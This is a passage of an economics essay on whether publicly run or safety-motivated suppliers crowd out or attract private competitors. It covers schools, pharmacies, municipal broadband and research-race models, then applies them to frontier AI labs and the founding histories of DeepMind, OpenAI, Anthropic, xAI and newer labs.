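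Bassok and colleagues found the largest increases in the most rural areas, which fits the models well. Where there are too few children to cover a private centre's fixed costs, the state has no private centre to displace or potential entrant to discourage.

### Private schools that closed and pharmacies that lost sales

Expanding public schooling caused private schools to close in the Dominican Republic. The government aimed to increase the number of public classrooms by 78 percent within five years, according to *The Competitive Effects of Improved Public Provision*. Neilson, Dinerstein and Otero (2020) found in *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* that a new public school significantly increased public enrolment, and that a large number of private schools then closed.

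The number of children limits how much total enrolment can grow, so new public places mostly have to take pupils from private schools or relieve crowded public ones. Some displacement was inevitable. But the private schools that survived also lowered their fees and improved their quality, whereas under the neutrality result they would have carried on as before. Their response suggests that they had been able to charge more, or offer less, because parents had few alternatives.

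Chile's public pharmacies had a much smaller effect. Municipalities opened them in 146 of 344 counties between October 2015 and April 2018, and the timing depended partly on unexpected delays in getting sanitary permits. Atal and colleagues used this variation in timing to estimate the effect on private pharmacies, following monthly prescription drug sales in 66 local markets from 2014 to 2018. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies were selling 3.8 percent less, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.2 percent.

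Public pharmacies had about 4 percent of the market by the end of 2018, so private pharmacies lost about as much as the public ones gained. Atal and colleagues conclude that most of the effect was business stealing. They couldn't measure total sales, and they base this conclusion partly on avoidable hospital admissions, which might have fallen if many more people had been getting their medicines. Admissions did not measurably fall, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

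These figures measure sales, not the number of pharmacies. A county of average size with a public pharmacy has about 13 private ones, so a 3.8 percent loss equals about half of one pharmacy's sales. If any closed, the first would be those that were barely breaking even, and eighteen months may be too short to see closures. The loss of sales was still growing at that point.

The loss was also larger in markets where private pharmacies were close to a public one (4.4 percent) than where they were farther away (3.2 percent). Anderson and colleagues warned that this kind of local competition could undermine neutrality.

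### Municipal internet networks and the threat of them

Many American cities have built their own fibre-optic networks alongside those of private cable and telephone companies. A private company that expects its city to build one may cancel a planned upgrade because it would have to share the customers, or it may upgrade early so that the city no longer sees a need to build. The threat of public entry can therefore reduce or increase private investment, even in cities that never build a network.

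In a Pomona College *Q&A* from when President Biden's infrastructure plan was before Congress, the economist Kyle Wilson estimated that about one municipal network in five was in an area where a private company would otherwise have installed fibre within 20 years. He also estimated that, for every municipal network, the threat of public entry led to 1.7 private upgrades elsewhere. By these estimates, public entry induced far more private investment than it displaced.

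Wilson's published paper, *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?* (2025), finds the opposite, that municipal networks crowd out more private fibre than they induce. He estimates households' demand for broadband, combines it with a model of how private companies and cities decide over time whether to enter and invest, and simulates a ban on public entry.

Both sets of figures depend on what private companies would have built if the cities had stayed out, which nobody can observe. The reversal shows that the answer depends heavily on how economists model those companies' plans. The later estimate deserves more weight because it comes from the peer-reviewed article, but neither is precise enough to settle the question.

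The article also estimates that, over ten years of the ban, consumers and municipal networks would together lose $27 billion and private companies would gain $23 billion. Public entry therefore raises welfare by about $4 billion, even though it reduces private investment. The $23 billion gain is also evidence that this market is far from free entry. In Matsumura and Kanda's model, a ban would bring in new firms until private profits were back at zero. Here, existing broadband companies would keep a large gain, which implies that new competitors would not arrive fast enough to remove it.

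An earlier study, Landgraf (2020), also suggests that public networks discourage private investment. Cities with their own electric utility can start an internet service more easily, while some states restrict such services by law. Comparing cities across these conditions helps to separate the effect of the threat of a municipal network from the effect of an actual one. According to *Reinvigorating communities will take more than broadband*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Landgraf found that private cable and telephone companies offered lower top speeds where a municipal service existed.

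Threats of entry can matter even when they don't come from a government. Wilson and Xiao (2018) studied local broadband markets from 1999 to 2007 and found that the first provider arrived three years later on average where a potential competitor threatened to enter. Each year of delay is associated with present-day download speeds that are 11 percent lower. This finding is compatible with the 1.7 upgrades in Wilson's interview because the companies were in different positions. An existing company that upgrades early protects customers it already has, while for a company that has yet to enter, the prospect of a rival only makes the market less attractive.

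There is some evidence that public networks can draw competitors in. In *Empirical Study*, Ford found strong evidence that municipal communications networks in Florida increased entry by competing private carriers. A city can, for example, lower entry costs by leasing capacity to companies that couldn't afford to lay their own cables. The website Community Networks, which carries Ford's study, also quotes research that found municipal providers did not keep competing telephone carriers out.

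However, the Florida result is not firm evidence of cause and effect, because cities may build networks where business demand is already growing, and that demand would attract carriers anyway.

### When the marginal supplier seeks profit

The same question applies to non-profit suppliers, even when no government is involved. *The Nonprofit Sector and Industry Performance* (Lakdawalla and Philipson, 2006) analyses industries in which non-profits and for-profits coexist and the marginal supplier seeks profit. The numerical market from earlier sections shows why it matters which supplier is marginal.

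Suppose a non-profit has the same costs as its rivals but values each unit it supplies at 4, on top of any money it earns. It behaves like a for-profit firm whose costs are 4 lower per unit. At a price of 4, it makes 4 units, while a for-profit makes 2.

| Non-profits | For-profits | Total output | Price | Profit of each non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16.0 | 4.00 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
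| 3 | 2 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 17.1 | 2.86 | −2.1 |

Each of the first four non-profits replaces two for-profits, and total output stays at 16 units. The fifth has no for-profit left to replace, so total output rises, but all five then lose money and need donations to continue.

For-profits and non-profits can coexist here only if something limits the number of non-profits, such as a shortage of donors or willing founders. If non-profits entered whenever they could break even, they would push the price down to about 3.47, and no for-profit could survive.

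This suggests that watching who enters when demand grows can reveal which kind of supplier is marginal. In the example with three non-profits, if demand grows so that the price becomes 22 minus total output, a third for-profit enters and supplies all of the growth, while the non-profits still make 4 units each. In an industry that behaves like this, an additional non-profit would probably leave total output unchanged. Where non-profits or public bodies are the only suppliers, as with preschool in some remote areas, an additional one can raise output.

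### How far these markets resemble AI development

Broadband is the closest of these markets to frontier AI. In both, companies have to invest heavily before their first sale, only a few can do so, and each has to guess what the others will build. A company that expects to share customers with a safety-motivated lab might likewise abandon its plans to develop AI, or hurry to establish itself first. A lab that publishes its research also makes entry cheaper for others, as a city does when it leases out its cables.

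Public suppliers, however, can often charge less than it costs to serve their customers. Atal and colleagues estimate that the average Chilean public pharmacy loses about $164,000 a year, which its municipality has to cover. An AI lab that depends on investors is less able to keep competitors out by pricing below cost.

The markets also differ in how much demand can grow. A district has only so many children to teach and patients to treat, so a new supplier soon competes for the customers of existing ones. Demand for AI is still growing quickly, and new uses appear as the models improve. A new lab can therefore find customers without taking them from other labs, at least for a time, and its success may persuade investors to fund another lab.

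Finally, preschools, pharmacies and local internet services operate in many separate places, so researchers can compare places that have a public supplier with places that don't. Frontier AI developers sell to much the same customers worldwide, so there is no comparable market without a safety-motivated lab. Any estimate of such a lab's effect on entry has to rely on the timing of other companies' decisions and the reasons their founders and investors gave.

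## Free entry into a research race: models from 1979 to 2026

In the markets described so far, firms sell a product that already exists. AI developers also compete to make discoveries first, and the winner may earn far more than the runner-up. Economists model such a contest as a race for a prize. When one contestant tries harder, the others become less likely to win, much as one firm's extra output lowers the price its rivals receive.

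*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a research race between identical firms. The more a firm spends on research, the higher its success rate, which is its chance of making the discovery in any short period. Discovery times are random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

Let *a* be one firm's success rate and *A* the sum of all firms' rates. The average wait for the discovery is 1/*A*, and the firm's chance of being first is *a*/*A*. If the prize is *V* and the interest rate is *r*, the firm's expected winnings in today's money are *aV*/(*r* + *A*). With *a* fixed, a larger *A* lowers these winnings because a rival is more likely to win.

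In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), firms pay a fixed cost to enter and then a running cost until one of them succeeds. This change reverses Loury's finding that each firm does less research when it has more rivals.

The table compares the two assumptions for a prize of 2 and an interest rate of 1. A firm with a success rate of *a* pays *a*² once in Loury's version and in every period in Lee and Wilde's.

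| Firms | Rate of each, cost paid once | Total rate | Rate of each, running cost | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.65 | 0.91 | 4.55 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 2.42 | 0.95 | 8.53 |

If a firm pays for its research at the start, an additional rival lowers its chance of a return, so it spends less. If it pays as it goes, an additional rival also shortens the time for which it expects to pay, so its expected costs fall in the same proportion as its expected winnings. A firm with many rivals also has little to lose by ending the race sooner, and it tries harder than it would alone. With either kind of cost, more firms bring the discovery sooner. Training AI models involves both, since a developer commits to data centres in advance and pays for salaries and electricity as it goes.

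### Why the race gets overcrowded

Loury found that research races are wasteful in two ways. For any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society because it ignores how its investment lowers its rivals' chances of winning. Under free entry, firms also keep entering until expected profit is zero, which brings in too many. This second result requires research to become more productive with scale at first. Otherwise, tiny research efforts would be worthwhile and an unlimited number of firms would enter. In Lee and Wilde's version, a fixed entry cost also limits the number of firms.

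The following illustration uses Lee and Wilde's kind of costs, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimated from the AI industry. The prize is 2, the interest rate is 1, the entry cost *K* is 0.1 and a success rate of *a* costs *a*² per period. There are many small potential entrants, and each takes the total rate *A* as given. An entrant's expected profit is

(2*a* − *a*²) / (1 + *A*) − 0.1.

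A firm's best choice is *a* = 1 whatever *A* is, which leaves it 1/(1 + *A*) − 0.1. Firms enter until this is zero, so *A* = 9 and nine firms race.

Nine firms aren't really enough for each to ignore its effect on the total, but assuming they do makes little difference. If each firm accounted for its effect, it would choose a rate of 0.95 and the total would be 8.98.

With *n* firms racing at a rate of 1, and a discovery worth as much to society as to the winner, the total expected gain is *n*/(1 + *n*) − 0.1*n*. The gain is highest with two firms, at 0.47. With nine, it is zero because the firms spend the prize's whole expected value trying to win it.

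Nine firms could still be the right number in this example, but only if the discovery were worth 11 to society, or five and a half times the prize. A cure for a common disease might be worth that much. But a discovery that might also cause a catastrophe could be worth less to society than the prize, and then even two firms might be too many.

### When some contestants cooperate

Erkal and Piccinin (2010), in *Cooperative R&D under uncertainty with free entry*, studied races in which some of the firms choose their research efforts together. Unlike most earlier authors, they let other firms enter freely, both into the race and into the market for the resulting product. According to Anderson and colleagues, cooperation in this model brings more firms into the race but leaves the total rate of innovation unchanged, whether or not the partners share what they find.

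As in a product market, new firms replace whatever effort the partners withdraw. Anderson and colleagues infer that such cooperation can't benefit society through its effect on total innovation.

Suppose three of the firms in the illustration agree to maximize their joint profit, and every firm takes its own influence into account. Each partner cuts its rate from 0.95 to 0.85, because it now considers the harm its effort does to the other two. With a fixed number of rivals, this would delay the discovery. Under free entry, new firms make up the difference and the total rate stays at 8.98. Each partner's expected earnings, before subtracting the entry cost, fall from 0.100 to 0.098, so the partners lose a little. This fits Erkal and Piccinin's finding that cooperation can be profitable under free entry only if the partners share their results.

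The neutrality result requires some firms outside the agreement to join the race. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cooperative R&D under Uncertainty with Free Entry*, Erkal (2007) found that cooperation raises the total rate of innovation if no outside firm joins.

### A safety-motivated lab joins

Now suppose a safety-motivated lab joins the race and supplies a rate of 3. If other firms expect this before they decide whether to enter, only six enter, and the total rate is still 9. The race has seven contestants instead of nine, and the discovery arrives just as soon on average.

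This depends on timing. If nine firms have already paid the entry cost when the lab arrives, none has a reason to leave, because each still expects to gain 1/13, or about 0.08, by continuing. That is less than the 0.1 it paid, but more than the zero it would get by leaving. The total rises to 12 and stays there until someone succeeds. If instead the lab had started the race with six rivals and then withdrew, three new firms could enter and restore the total to 9. Free entry can therefore offset a lab's departure more quickly than its unexpected arrival.

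For any prize and entry cost, the total rate is

*A* = *V*²/(4*K*) − *r*,

provided that at least one small entrant is in the race. The formula does not include the lab's own rate, so the lab can change the total only if it changes the marginal entrant's prize or costs.

The lab might reduce those costs by publishing its methods. If other firms could enter for 0.08 instead of 0.1, the total would rise by 28 percent, to 11.5. The lab may also help its rivals unintentionally, when former employees start their own companies and take its methods with them.

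The lab might also make winning less valuable. Suppose firms expected a prize of 1.8 instead of 2 because the lab could soon offer a product to compete with any winner's. Each firm would choose a lower rate, 0.9, and fewer would enter. Together, these changes would reduce the total by 21 percent, to 7.1, although the prize would be only 10 percent smaller.

One proposal for reducing the prize is a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to give away part of any extraordinary profit. The total would fall to 7.1 if every entrant had to give up a tenth of the prize, but it would stay at 9 if only the safety-motivated lab made the promise, because the marginal entrant could still win 2.

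### Who wins the race

The lab can also reduce the risk of disaster by winning the race. Suppose a discovery carries a 5 percent chance of disaster if the lab makes it and a 20 percent chance if any other firm does. Suppose also that the lab contributes a third of the total discovery rate, so it has a one-third chance of being first. The overall risk is then a third of 5 percent plus two thirds of 20 percent, or 15 percent, compared with 20 percent if the lab had stayed out.

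The next table combines this with the changes in prize and entry cost. The lab's rate is 3 whenever it takes part. A period is set at ten years to give the waits a scale, so an interest rate of 1 means about 10 percent a year.

| Situation | Total rate | Average wait | Lab's chance of being first | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lab | 9.0 | 13.3 months | – | 20.0% |
| Lab joins | 9.0 | 13.3 months | 33% | 15.0% |
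| Lab joins, entry cost falls to 0.08 | 11.5 | 10.4 months | 26% | 16.1% |
| Lab joins, prize falls to 1.8 | 7.1 | 16.9 months | 42% | 13.7% |

When the lab's published methods make entry cheaper, the lab is less likely to win, so its care reduces the overall risk by less. It could offset this if the same publications helped its rivals become safer. Lowering their risk from 20 percent to about 18.5 percent would bring the overall risk back to 15 percent.

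The earlier discovery does further harm if safety research needs time. In the AI race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a month of safety research at the baseline rate lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8 percent. If a similar effect held here, losing three months would matter more than the fall in the lab's chance of winning.

If the lab were no safer than its rivals, publishing methods that made entry cheaper would only bring the same danger sooner.

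### Models of an AI race

The best-known model of an AI race takes the number of teams as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose how much care to take, but more care slows the team down. The team with the best combination of ability and haste wins, and its level of care determines the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that although every team gets nothing if disaster strikes, each has an incentive to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same.

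Armstrong and his colleagues found that additional teams can increase the danger. One reason is that the best team can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead of the second best. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams but a sixth with five.

By this reasoning, founding a safety-motivated lab makes matters worse by adding a team only if no other team stays out as a result. In the illustration above, the lab reduced the number of contestants from nine to seven, so an effect that depends on the number of teams would work in the lab's favour. But the lab would add a team if the others had already entered, or if it persuaded investors that the race was worth joining.

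Naudé and Dimitri, in *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), do ask who finds it worthwhile to compete. They use an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part, and Naudé and Dimitri expect there never to be very many because advanced AI is so difficult. They recommend taxing AI and using public procurement to reduce what contestants can win and raise the amount of research needed to compete. In the illustration, these measures correspond to a smaller prize and a higher entry cost, which apply to the marginal entrant as well as the leaders.

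Few, if any, AI-race models from 2025 and 2026 let free entry determine the number of developers. Gan varies the number of labs but sets it from outside the model. In the baseline, three labs share the risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but under a rule that bound them all, it would take 69 months.

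Labs race mostly because they are competing for the prize, but also because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With more labs, each bears a smaller part and races harder, provided that the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many labs share the work. If each lab instead brings a fixed danger of its own, labs may devote less computing power to capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases. The figures describe a scenario, since Gan assumes the racing speed, sets the strength of the contest to produce it, and takes the baseline risk of catastrophe, 75 percent at full speed, from another group's worked example.

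Gan leaves out the decision to enter, which has a similar problem. A company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so that danger gives it little reason to stay out. If it believes it would be more careful than the others, the danger is even a reason to enter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a related idea, the "Saviour's Trap", whose first form depends on players having different beliefs about the risk.

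The missing entry decision matters most for Gan's result on open research. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real publication falls short of this because labs publish with a delay and keep some findings private. Free entry adds another difficulty, because published findings also make it cheaper to join the race. In the illustration, publication that cut the entry cost to 0.08 would leave the total at 9 only if it also reduced the prize by about 11 percent, to 1.79. Publication might well reduce the prize by helping others imitate the winner. Publishing methods that help newcomers start but not catch up would be more likely to speed up the race.

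Two studies use games with fixed numbers of players to find out how people or language models behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses two players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to larger groups. In each round, a player may advance safely by 1 step or unsafely by 1.5. The race lasts an unpredictable number of rounds, with a minimum of five and an average of nine. The leader then wins a prize, but a player that has often chosen the unsafe step is more likely to lose everything it has earned. Such experiments can show how a player reacts to being behind, but not whether it would have chosen to enter the race.

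The effect of free entry is clearest when labs cooperate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for labs to share computing power and data, and charges them a fee. The proposal assumes that labs make faster progress when they cooperate, which raises the risk of catastrophe, and the fee is meant to cover that additional risk. In Erkal and Piccinin's model, cooperation would not speed up progress as long as some outsiders stayed in the race, so there would be no additional risk to charge for. The assumption is more plausible if the cooperating labs are the only serious contestants, because Erkal found that cooperation speeds up innovation in that case.

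### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), frontier AI companies are racing for shares of a growing market and spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development. Few companies can afford that, so the restriction to a whole number of firms matters here.

Suppose that the entry cost in the illustration is 0.3 and that each firm still chooses a rate of 1. Two firms enter, and a third would lose money. If both firms expect a lab to join with a rate of 0.3, they still enter, and the total rate, including the lab's, rises from 2 to 2.3. If the lab's rate is 0.5, one of the two firms stays out and the total falls to 1.5. With so few firms, the same kind of lab could speed up the race or slow it down, depending on whether one rival was already close to staying out.

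Potential entrants also differ. In the races modeled by Loury and by Lee and Wilde, a firm that has worked for years is no closer to the discovery than one that started yesterday. AI developers, however, build up experience, data and computing power, and a large technology company can enter more cheaply than a new one. Suppose that the first entrant pays 0.02 and each later one pays 0.01 more than the one before, so that the ninth pays 0.1. Nine firms still enter without the lab, for a total rate of 9. If the lab joins with a rate of 3, fewer than two firms stay out and the total rises to 10.6, so their absence offsets less than half of the lab's contribution.

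Scarce chips have the opposite effect. If the lab's purchases made computing power 10 percent more expensive for everyone, each entrant would choose a rate of 0.91 and the total would fall to about 8.1, including the lab's share. This effect would fade as chipmakers expanded. While the supply of chips is fixed, it limits the total no matter who enters, and how developers use the chips matters more. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

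The other assumption in doubt is that firms stay out when they expect to lose money. Some investors accept losses for years, and a technology company may finance its AI division out of other income. Accepting losses does not by itself overturn the neutrality result. If investors in every entrant were willing to lose 0.02, for example because they enjoyed the prestige, the effect would be the same as an entry cost of 0.08, and the total would be 11.5 with or without the lab. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If investors believed the prize was 2.2, the total would be 11.1, and a lab whose early success encouraged that belief would speed up the race.

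Neutrality fails if firms keep getting funded whatever their prospects. The lab could not discourage a government or a rich parent company that was determined to stay in the race, and if all nine firms had such backers, the lab would add its full rate of 3 to the total.

The lab itself probably also needs investors who value something besides profit. If it has the same costs as its rivals and only one research team, it breaks even at a rate of 1 and loses money at any other. At a rate of 3, it would expect to lose 0.4, four times the entry cost. It could avoid the loss by running three teams, each at a rate of 1, but it would then pay the entry cost three times. To supply a third of the race's research with a single team, the lab must either find such investors or be more efficient than its rivals.

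## Whether safety-motivated labs have drawn in or kept out other developers, 2010 to 2026

In the models of a research race, a lab affects how many others join by changing what they can expect to win or what it costs them to start. Founders of AI labs have often said they wanted to keep someone else from winning, a motive those models leave out. A strong rival should discourage an entrant who only wants the prize, but it may attract one who fears what the rival would do if it won.

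A founder's stated reasons don't prove what caused a lab to open. Founders like to present their motives as good, particularly in court, so an email from before the opening is better evidence of them than testimony ten years later. Even if the stated reason is sincere, the same people might have started a similar lab without it, or someone else might have.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to TIME, its mission is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg has led its work on AGI safety. Hassabis recalls in an interview on Versolexis that almost nobody was working on AI at the time, so a rival lab probably did not prompt the founding.

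But worries about AI may have helped DeepMind raise money. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky, a writer who later became known for predicting disaster from AI, helped connect DeepMind with the investor Thiel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's post may exaggerate, since Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that quotes it, treats it as a jab at a critic. But Hagey's account supports the part about DeepMind's funding.

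Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis discussed how the sale inspired Altman and Elon Musk to join forces. An email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is consistent with this. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Altman wrote the email more than six months before the lab's launch, though he was also courting a donor who worried about AI.

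Musk gave a more personal account at the 2026 trial, testifying that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of sour grapes. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict didn't settle their dispute about the company's history.

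But both sides agree that fear of Google was a reason for founding OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) also reports that the founders presented OpenAI as an alternative to Google DeepMind.

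It is less clear whether OpenAI's founders would have acted if Google had never bought DeepMind. Altman's first email names only Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that he and Musk wanted a safer alternative to the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook. Google also had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which by Sutskever's estimate had about 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) in 2017. DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Google would therefore have looked formidable even without DeepMind. But in February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. DeepMind probably made the founders move faster, even if it wasn't their only reason for acting.

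On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". Fortune (2023) reports that Hassabis had already competed with Musk for Sutskever. OpenAI responded by adding $100,000 to the $175,000 salary it had first offered each founding employee. Competition for staff therefore raised the cost of entry by more than half for each researcher, but did not keep OpenAI out.

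### Anthropic

Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, where he helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

Amodei has emphasized different reasons for leaving OpenAI. In an interview for Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said he wanted to build a more trusted model. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* adds a difference of vision and his belief in scaling, the idea that larger models with more training perform much better. According to Business Today (2026), he told Bloomberg that year that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

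Other accounts place more emphasis on disputes over control. The Decoder describes quarrels over who would run the language-model projects and over whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, a prospect Amodei found unacceptable. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2023 press report, citing three people familiar with the events, that Amodei's group first asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed.

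Whichever motive mattered most, OpenAI was a more direct cause of Anthropic's founding than Google was of OpenAI's. Anthropic's founders objected to things at OpenAI, and they had also learned to build large language models there. Without OpenAI, Amodei might have stayed at Google and left over a similar quarrel, but he would have needed colleagues willing to follow him and investors who already believed in language models.

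### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 because Google was ahead, but Google's lead later discouraged him. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and he resigned as its co-chair the next month. By December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero unless it could raise billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's court filing (2025) says he left after his colleagues refused to give him control, so Google's lead was not his only reason.

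The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, then brought Musk back. He registered X.AI Corp on 9 March 2023, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Later that month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. In April he promised a "third option" beside Microsoft and Google that might be the best path to safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk Says He Will Launch Rival to Microsoft-Backed ChatGPT* (2023). He also complained that OpenAI had politically biased models and was no longer a non-profit.

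Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Most of xAI's 12 early staff (counting Musk) had worked at Google or DeepMind. Kyle Kosic, who came from OpenAI, said he was excited about xAI because he thought the biggest danger was a monopoly by a couple of companies.

Musk gave OpenAI as a reason for founding xAI, which hired people from OpenAI and entered a market where OpenAI had already shown there was demand. But Musk had said in 2018 that he would pursue AI at Tesla, so he might have built a chatbot after any company succeeded with one. He was also reacting partly to OpenAI's commercial turn, so his response is weak evidence of how he would have treated a lab that had kept to its original purpose.

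Sutskever left OpenAI too, and founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that the company raised $1 billion within four months and has since raised a total of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. The company's stated aim doesn't mention OpenAI, but Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, and without that record he could hardly have raised so much for a company with no product.

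### The new labs of 2025 and 2026

"Neolabs" are start-ups that put research ahead of immediate sales. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product. Most of the labs below are neolabs.

| Lab | Founder's previous employer or university | Reported funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
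| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $8 billion | A safe superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion | AI that extends human will and judgement |
| AMI Labs | Meta | Over $1 billion | AI that can plan ahead |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | $1 billion | Research tools for scientists and engineers |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion | Faster scientific progress |
| Flapping Airplanes | Stanford University | $180 million | New ways of training AI |

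Half of these founders came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but these well-known names are not a representative sample. Several other neolabs also hired from the big technology companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page reports that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with other senior Google employees as a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses.

Only some new labs were founded mainly because of safety. DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs because he expects language models to hit a dead end. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that many leading researchers share this doubt. Founders with that view enter because they think the leading labs have chosen the wrong method. A safer or more aggressive Anthropic would make little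 difference to their decision unless it changed what investors would fund.

Most neolabs are not yet frontier developers. The $23 billion raised by the 29 neolabs averages about $800 million each. OpenAI alone has signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune. That money is to be spent over many years, but it is more than 40 times what all the neolabs raised together. Counting new companies therefore overstates how much frontier competition has grown.

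Exits are harder to count, because a lab can keep its name after it stops training frontier models. Suleyman left DeepMind and in 2022 founded Inflection with Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft, a larger competitor, hired him and most of Inflection's staff, though Inflection survived as a company.

China's open-weight developers, which let anyone download their trained models, don't fit the pattern of founders leaving an American lab. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023. The Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in July 2017, years before OpenAI had a popular product. But DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's top Go player in China two months earlier, and some observers credit DeepMind's victories with persuading Chinese officials to take AI seriously. The plan also had other motives, including manufacturing and security,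 so AlphaGo may have affected its timing more than its existence.

### Demand, methods and people

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, according to Willison, and showed investors that a chatbot could sell. Mint describes investors as hunting for "the next OpenAI". In the model of a research race, this demonstration is like an increase in the expected prize, which attracts entrants whether or not the first lab intended it to.

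Another company would probably have shown the same demand before long. In October 2022 Altman expected that Stability AI, which had released a popular image generator, or someone else would soon release a model like GPT-3. Willison quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot that autumn, then reversed course partly because tools like Stability AI's had set off a boom in the AI business. OpenAI may therefore have brought the proof of demand forward by months rather than years.

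OpenAI also made entry easier by publishing its research. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk, a co-founder, that open AI research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was right in the short term because it helped with recruitment. A safety-motivated lab was therefore giving away its methods partly to compete for staff. Its rivals also published their methods. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which both ChatGPT and Claude depend. A newcomer could have learned a great deal even if OpenAI had published nothing.

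Departing employees take unpublished knowledge with them, and one departure can lead to another. According to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*, Behnam Neyshabur spent more than five years at Google DeepMind, then led a team at Anthropic before co-founding Mirendil.

However, a researcher who starts a lab also stops working at the old one, as Amodei did when he left Google for OpenAI and later OpenAI for Anthropic. Such moves add to total research only if the new lab makes people more productive, gives them more computing power or leads the old lab to hire replacements. Mint reports that neolabs are also drawing promising students out of universities, so not all of their staff come from existing labs.

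To show that safety-motivated labs cause more spin-outs than ordinary companies, we would need to compare departures per researcher, since a famous lab might produce many founders simply by employing many ambitious people.

### Training on a rival's outputs

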